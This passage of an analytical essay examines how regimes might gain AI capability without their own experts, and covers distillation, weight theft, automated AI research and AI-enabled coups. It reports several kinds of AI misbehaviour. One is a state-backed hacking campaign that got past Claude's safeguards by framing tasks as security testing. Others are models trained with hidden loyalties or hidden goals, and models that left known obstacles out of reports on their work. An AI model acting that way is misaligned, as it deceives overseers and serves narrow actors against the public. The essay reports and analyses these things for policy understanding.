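| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two general estimates differ partly because they use different methods. Epoch AI treats an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the estimated lag grows from four months to six.

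Even six months may be too low an estimate. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a programming test that CAISI had not published, they scored 42% and 61%.

Whether this lag matters depends on what the actor wants to do. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 index points is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a large gap for a government that hopes to out-hack a rival. Last winter's best model is probably good enough for a police force that wants software to sort messages. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, whereas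 hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

This route needs few experts. CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. A handful of good engineers could do the same, though serving a whole country would take far more people and chips. Smaller models need even fewer people and chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the test scores of frontier models within a year. A hidden group with one competent programmer could therefore run a model close to last year's best, at least on those tests.

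Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban.

Scott Alexander anticipated this problem in *Should AI Be Open?*, where he imagined scientists in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb and so sent every household instructions for building one from car parts. Today's open models are far less dangerous than that, and they have benefits. AISI points out that hospitals or companies can run them without sending private data to anyone, and that safety researchers need access to weights. But a developer who publishes a model has to judge its danger correctly the first time.

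### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer collects many of its answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A few people can make a simple copy of an advanced model. In 2023 a small team at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, a Meta model trained on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, found that such copies mostly learned the stronger model's confident style. Human raters liked the copies' answers, even though the copies had improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

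Larger efforts to copy a model do better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models. R1 scored about 80% on a difficult American mathematics competition. A copy with 32 billion weights scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. The smallest copy still scored 84% on an easier mathematics test, so a copy can do well on one test even if it has lost much of the original's ability.

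#### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek also asked Claude for safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

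The American government took up the complaint in April, when the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to allow sanctions on those responsible, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reported. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3.

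In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, and said distillation was at the core of how these companies developed AI. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also challenged DeepSeek's claim that it had trained a model for $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the cost of the data it had copied.

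China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", Lawfare reported. In July the commerce ministry said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). In September it described distillation as a normal way for models to learn from one another and accused the United States of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

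The ministry has a point about double standards. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. But the ministry's complaint concerns whether distillation is acceptable, and it doesn't rebut the more specific claim that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts.

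#### How much distillation helps

How much distillation has improved Chinese models is harder to determine, because nobody outside these companies knows how good the models would be without it. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges by Anthropic's own figures, so copying from Claude probably explains little of its success, though the agencies say it copied other American models too. The evidence that distillation helped MiniMax is stronger. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1.

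Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets such companies get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. To reason well, a model also has to be trained on its own attempts at solving problems, which takes chips and engineers even after distillation. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have a lot to work out for themselves.

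Distillation therefore does more to reduce the number of discoveries a laboratory has to make than the number of people it has to employ. A company with hundreds of researchers, like DeepSeek, can use it to stay close to the leaders, while a country without such a laboratory would get a model more like Alpaca.

American companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, giving suspected copiers worse answers, or keeping their best models private. Lawfare argues that Chinese laboratories will probably find ways around such measures and that limits on chip sales would work better. Anthropic makes a similar argument, noting that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, but it competes with the Chinese laboratories and could benefit from such limits.

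### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same model the developer has, even if the developer has never released it. The main study of this danger is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and sorted attackers into five classes. An amateur might spend a few days and up to $1,000. A criminal gang might use ten people and $1 million. In the strongest class, a state makes the theft a top priority and devotes about a thousand people and up to $1 billion to it.

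The study described the level of security needed against each class of attacker. It concluded that nobody could yet provide the highest level, and that reaching it would take years and help from governments. Stealing advanced AI therefore also requires skilled people, but they are hackers and spies, and some states, such as North Korea, have already trained them.

Developers have improved their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because a frontier model's file is very large, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. But Anthropic said these measures were not designed to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as a state that targets the company specifically. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also tightened its rules on who could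 see its most secret work.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading company's frontier model weights. The best-known leaks came through people who had legitimate access. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. He had taken documents about Google's chips and data centres rather than model weights.

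Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should protect model weights as they protect other dangerous secrets, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't get them, though they acknowledge that tight security makes a laboratory less productive. They also warn that employees may leak a model for ideological reasons. A fanatical movement with one member who has access to the weights might therefore obtain a model that a state would otherwise need hundreds of hackers to steal.

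Anyone who stole a model would still need chips and a few engineers to run it. They would have only that version, so unless they could train a successor, they would have to steal again within a year or so to keep up. A state that can legally download a model almost as good also has less reason to steal one.

### Hiring foreigners

A regime can also recruit experts from abroad, which lets it build AI before it has trained its own scientists. The project still needs just as many people.

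The United Arab Emirates, a wealthy authoritarian monarchy, is the clearest example. It founded a university for AI in 2019 and later hired Eric Xing, a Chinese-born professor from Carnegie Mellon University, to run it. Another Emirati institute used an international staff to build the Falcon models. Falcon-40B impressed many people when it came out in May 2023, but it scored 22 points lower on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4, which had been released two months earlier. That difference is nearly three times the recent gap between open and closed models. In 2025 Xing's university built K2 Think on top of a model from Alibaba.

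Few dictatorships could recruit foreign experts the way the Emirates can. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Besides high pay, the Emirates can offer safety, good schools and easy travel, none of which North Korea can offer. Hired experts can also leave when they get a better offer or when the regime frightens them, so they are harder to keep than citizens.

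### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

The Soviet Union based its main computers on an American design, so a whole industry relied on copying. The results suggest that copying can harm a country's own engineers.

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs, so customers who bought a bigger machine didn't have to rewrite their programs. Soviet factories were making several kinds of computer, such as the Minsk and Ural machines, that mostly couldn't run one another's programs. In December 1967 the Soviet government ordered the development of a single compatible family, and over the next two years officials settled on IBM's design.

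According to Boris Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), leading designers opposed copying IBM, including Sergei Lebedev, who had built some of the Soviet Union's first computers, and Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural machines. They preferred to work with the British company ICL, which would have given Soviet engineers a partner to learn from. But officials wanted IBM's software, which was worth more than any one machine and which they could take without paying.

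Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project. N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman explain in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) that the engineers built their own circuits to follow the same instructions as IBM's machines, rather than copying the machines part by part. The first machines were ready in about 1972, and factories eventually made more than 15,000.

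The copying gave Soviet organisations large numbers of a standard computer and let programmers use a huge stock of American software. But the government wound down the Minsk and Ural lines, and Rameev left computer design. Engineers who might have designed new systems spent years working out how IBM's programs worked. Lebedev's institute kept building its own fast machines, mostly for military and scientific users.

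The Soviet Union never caught up by copying IBM computers. IBM began delivering System/360 in 1965, and the first copies appeared about seven years later. By then IBM was selling its successor, System/370, and Soviet-bloc machines modelled on System/370 arrived only in the late 1970s. The lag stayed at about six or seven years because copying couldn't begin until the original existed.

Trouble getting good components and equipment probably caused more of the lag than copying did. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives, and Western export controls made it hard to buy the equipment they needed. Lebedev's institute designed the Elbrus computers for missile defence without copying IBM, but poor components delayed them too. If the government had chosen original designs throughout, it might have kept better designers but still had slow computers.

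Chinese AI companies also have to wait for American models before they can distill them, but they have stayed months behind rather than years, and they have kept doing their own research. DeepSeek has published methods that laboratories elsewhere have adopted, whereas few Western engineers had any reason to study a Soviet version of an IBM machine. The Soviet mistake would be easier to repeat in a country with only one national laboratory that was told to imitate.

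### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that spying and hacking do not make it easy to catch up with a leader in military technology, because weapons have become so complex that a country can no longer build them from stolen plans alone. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small flaw in one can affect many others. Engineers learn to deal with such problems through long experience, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge spread across a large organisation.

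Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy a rival's weapons. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany was building comparable ships within a few years because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. China has had access to a great deal of stolen information about American stealth fighters, but it still struggled for years to develop its own, the J-20, and first flew it with Russian engines because it couldn't make good enough ones. They conclude that an imitator now needs an industry almost as advanced as the leader's.

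The Soviet atomic bomb fits this argument fairly well, since espionage saved only a year or two and the Soviet Union already had excellent physicists. China's recent progress fits less well, because China now builds J-20s in large numbers with its own engines. The difficulties delayed China but did not stop it.

Software can be copied perfectly in a few minutes, without the factory needed to copy a jet engine. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore doesn't apply to using a copied model on suitable chips.

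Their argument does apply to the ability to make the next model. Someone who has a model's weights can't learn from them which experiments failed, how the developer chose its data or how it kept thousands of chips working together. The argument also applies to the chips, which are among the hardest products in the world to copy. And a model inside a weapon has to work with sensors, radios and soldiers, so a military that wants AI-guided drones can't get the whole system by downloading a model.

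### What states have used AI for

Most detailed evidence about states' use of chatbots comes from reports by the companies that sell them. These reports include only what each company noticed on its own service, and outsiders usually can't check who was responsible. They don't cover ministries that run open-weight models on their own computers.

#### Espionage

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described the most advanced case then known. It said that a group sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers built a system that gave Claude small tasks and presented them as legitimate security testing.

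Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. But Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information labeled as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check them. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone to confirm the account.

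The campaign shows that a state's hackers can do more with fewer people. It is weaker evidence that a state could manage without hackers, because skilled people built the system and chose the targets.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans who held remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities were using Claude to pass interviews and do the work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. If Anthropic is right, the government can now earn money from people it would once have considered unqualified.

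#### Surveillance and propaganda

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to flag travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese government has imprisoned in large numbers. Another had asked for promotional material for a tool that searches social media for political and religious content. OpenAI had no evidence that ChatGPT ran either system, but the requests show what some officials or contractors wanted to build, and they are consistent with Chinese police buying facial recognition after unrest.

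In February 2026 OpenAI described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT almost as a diary of a campaign against the government's critics. The campaign seemed to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of false accounts. The user asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but he later returned with reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The number of staff suggests that AI had not yet replaced much of the labour.

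Google's January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, found similarly ordinary uses. Among the hackers Google tracked, those working for the Iranian government used its Gemini model the most. They and others used it to research targets, fix code and write or translate text. Google judged that this made them faster but didn't give them new abilities. Models have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's espionage case came only ten months later.

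### What extremist groups have used AI for

There is less evidence about extremist groups, and most of it concerns propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation that monitors such groups online, had collected more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist channels by late 2023. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, its supporters released news bulletins with an AI-generated presenter. Europol's 2025 report on terrorism in the European Union also describes extremists using AI to produce propaganda.

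AI translation may matter more than AI-generated newsreaders. Islamic State once needed volunteers who knew each language it wanted to recruit in. One person can now publish the same speech in a dozen languages on the day it is released. This helps small groups most, because they have the fewest translators.

Violent individuals have also asked chatbots for technical information. Police said that the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning it. American prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in California that May had asked an AI program about explosives. Neither man belonged to an organised group, and it isn't clear that they learned anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

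None of these cases resembles Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to run its own weapons laboratories. That may be because the groups lack people who could use more advanced help, or because investigators rarely see what a group does with a downloaded model.

### What still needs compute and skilled operators

Running a copied model is cheap for some purposes. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. None of these runs faced active defenders. The open models made less progress than the best closed ones, but a few hundred attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost only a few hundred dollars.

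Reading a whole population's messages might also be affordable. If a government had a model read 5,000 tokens a day for each of 25 million people, it would process 125 billion tokens a day. At the price of GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, that would cost about $57,500 a day, or $21 million a year. The real cost could be several times higher, because AISI's price comes from long hacking runs, which contain a lot of text that the model has already read, and providers often charge less for such text. North Korea could still pay, but it could hardly send its citizens' messages to a foreign company, so it would need its own chips, which would be difficult to get.

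Analysing video from millions of cameras would take far more computing power, though more specialised software already does much of that work. Running many thousands of copies of a leading model on research would take data centres that only a few countries have. An actor that relies on open models also needs foreign companies to keep publishing them. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping its models closed and that Meta has moved back and forth between open and closed models.

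Skilled operators matter most when mistakes are hard to see. A propagandist who knows the language can tell whether a translated leaflet reads well. A frightened official who receives a list of supposed dissidents from a model cannot easily check it, and may prefer to arrest everyone on it. A beginner who follows a model's advice in a laboratory may learn that it was wrong only after weeks of failed work.

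## Whether AI that does research will replace the scientists

A regime that copies a model gets only that version. Making a better one has required researchers, so the retention argument is strongest here. But AI systems now do part of this research. If they come to do nearly all of it, a ruler could imprison most of his human researchers and still make progress, and the premise that nothing can replace the experts would be false.

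### An illustration with a formula

Economists often describe production with a formula in which one input can partly stand in for another. For AI research, it could be:

R = L^α K^(1−α)

R is research output, L is human labour, and K is compute and the AI labour that runs on it. α is the weight of human labour, between 0 and 1, and it falls as AI takes over more of the work.

Suppose a purge halves L. If α is 0.5, output falls by about 29%, and the ruler needs twice as much compute to make up the loss. If α is 0.1, output falls by about 7%, and 8% more compute is enough. The table gives the share of output lost in these and some harsher cases.

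| What the project loses | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half its people | 29% | 7% |
| Nine-tenths of its people | 68% | 21% |
| Half its compute | 29% | 46% |
| Four-fifths of its compute | 55% | 77% |

Automating research could make a regime less dependent on its scientists but more dependent on whoever makes its chips, because computing power would matter more to research output. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large computing clusters, China had about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. If the two countries had equal numbers of equally good researchers, China's research output under the formula would be 45% of America's when α is 0.5, but only 23% when α is 0.1.

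These numbers are only an illustration, since there is no agreed measurement of α for an AI laboratory. The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, but the mathematicians Germany dismissed in 1933 and 1934 had done far more than their share of the important work.

Above all, the formula assumes that no task requires a person, so enough compute can make up for almost any loss of staff. Suppose AI systems propose 5,000 changes to a model each week, and a person has to check each change before the laboratory uses it. If 100 reviewers can each check ten changes a week, the laboratory can use at most 1,000. If half the reviewers leave, the limit falls to 500, and extra compute won't raise it. A laboratory where AI does 95% of the work could therefore depend completely on the people who do the other 5%.

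### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads. At that point the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

The same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers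 they could replace. The agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at solving these problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. This matters for the retention argument because newcomers have usually learned to fix such problems from experienced colleagues, and AI seems to be replacing some of that tacit knowledge. But OpenAI's agents work on OpenAI's own systems, and a regime that had only a copied model would have to build its own systems first.

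The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, or at least $150,000 over 250 working days. That is still less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of what a junior researcher there earns. Researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 a day.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company had not released a model with that rating to the public before.

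All these figures come from companies that sell AI and want investors. Tom's Hardware made this point about an earlier set of unaudited figures from Anthropic, which appeared days after the company filed to sell shares. One of those earlier figures measured how much faster models could make training code run, and it rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A computer can check that result, which makes it more convincing than a rating of who led a project, but it covers only a small part of research.

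### What outsiders found

The most thorough outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

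The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but describes that figure as very uncertain.

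Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. He also said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

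Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work. They estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These were informal polls, and METR (2026) had warned in May that people find it difficult to judge such gains accurately. Even if the employees are right, their twelvefold gain has coincided with only a twofold gain in the company's progress.

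Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can answer open research questions, which is closer to what a ruler without scientists would need. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not find the answers online. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

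The two studies are compatible, because METR measured the progress of people and AI working together, while Kirgis and colleagues tested AI working alone. A ruler could do without his scientists only if AI could do research alone. AI that assists researchers can make losing one of them more damaging. If each researcher gets twice as much done with AI, a laboratory that loses one loses twice as much research as it would have without AI. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that AI helps scientists, but much weaker evidence that it can replace them.

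### Which claims are forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, though it was less confident of this than before (Benzinga, 2026). METR later reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the threshold.

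On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but this was partly a prediction. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based the announcement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a more aggressive forecast by Benjamin Todd in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend covers only a few months, and the tasks that remain may be the hardest to automate. OpenAI expects such tasks to become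 the main bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic removed its analysis of this question from the public version.

Nobody claims that an AI system can already replace a whole laboratory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor as possible but not inevitable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI systems couldn't do this yet but might be able to soon.

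### The power to refuse

Replacing scientists with AI would also remove people who can refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin had taken refuge. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters had tanks and controlled the ministries, but they depended on a few hundred armed men who did not want to attack a crowd.

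Employees of AI companies have used the same power. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave in support of him, and he was back within days. They could presumably have made the same threat to oppose him.

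A single scientist who refuses to work does much less. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and Pyotr Kapitsa left the Soviet bomb project, but both countries still built the weapon. Even Google's employees ended only their own company's part in Project Maven, and other contractors took over the work. A lone scientist is more dangerous to a government when he can tell outsiders what it is doing, as Vladimir Pasechnik did with Biopreparat.

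Being needed may also protect experts, even if they never refuse anything. When Lev Altshuler criticised Lysenko, Beria asked whether the bomb project needed him and then let him stay. If a machine could have done Altshuler's work, Beria might have decided differently. AI that replaces experts could therefore make purges more likely, because rulers would have less to lose from them.

### AI-enabled coups

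Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this concern in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. AI that was better than the best human experts and could control robots might do all those jobs while obeying one person.

Davidson and his co-authors describe how a coup could happen without anyone openly planning it. During a confrontation with a rival country, an army might hurry to buy robot soldiers. Its suppliers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey. A small part of the army may be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded when they could keep other forces from intervening.

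A coup could also begin inside an AI company. A chief executive who had replaced most of the engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next model loyal to him without any other person knowing. That model could pass the secret loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although this is much easier than deceiving an army's inspectors.

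After such a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him take power. A dictator already in power could do the same without a coup.

The argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, but the proposed safeguards mostly suit democracies. Davidson and his co-authors want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and armies to buy AI from several suppliers. A dictator has little reason to let outsiders inspect the system that keeps him in power.

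An authoritarian ruler has reasons to fear advanced AI, though. Saddam Hussein split his government into competing agencies so that none could overthrow him, and a single AI system that controlled the army would remove that protection. The engineers who trained the system might make it loyal to themselves, and a foreign model might also contain a hidden loyalty. The ruler would need experts he trusted to look for these dangers, so he could not safely dismiss all his experts before he had the system.

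Davidson and his co-authors say the risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most also require armies or governments to adopt it. They considered such AI plausible within five or ten years. Current evidence about research agents supports part of their forecast, but it does not show that robots can replace soldiers or that a developer can make an AI reliably loyal to one person.

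### How much this would help a ruler who lacks scientists

A ruler who lost his scientists before AI could replace them would first have to get the AI from someone else. The best systems for this work may not be on sale. Much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's recent progress concerns models the company has used internally but not released. A regime might steal such a model, or wait for a similar one it could download, but it would then need enough chips to run thousands of copies and test their ideas. American chip controls would make this difficult even for China, and much harder for a poorer country.

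Automating research early may also help whoever is already ahead. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and doubles its pace, while its rival's pace stays the same. A year later the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen. Davidson and his co-authors expect a similar advantage for the first developer whose AI is better at research than people are.

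However, the rival might automate its own research or copy the leader's methods, which is why McCandlish did not want to publish them. The leader might also slow down. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also bars a new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for the first 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A government that ignored such limits could catch up while others waited. If a Chinese company took the lead, early automation would favour a one-party state.

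Somebody must also judge what the AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes it faster than people can review it. At OpenAI, people still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

An authoritarian ruler would have particular trouble with incomplete reports from AI, because he would need an expert to notice what was missing. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Iraq's nuclear scientists also left obstacles out of their reports, because they were afraid of Saddam. A model would not be afraid of being imprisoned, but the ruler would still get an incomplete report.

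He might need only fifty such experts, and a rich regime could probably keep that many content. But each would have more power to refuse than one scientist among thousands, and purging ten of them could stop the project unless AI had learned to do their work.
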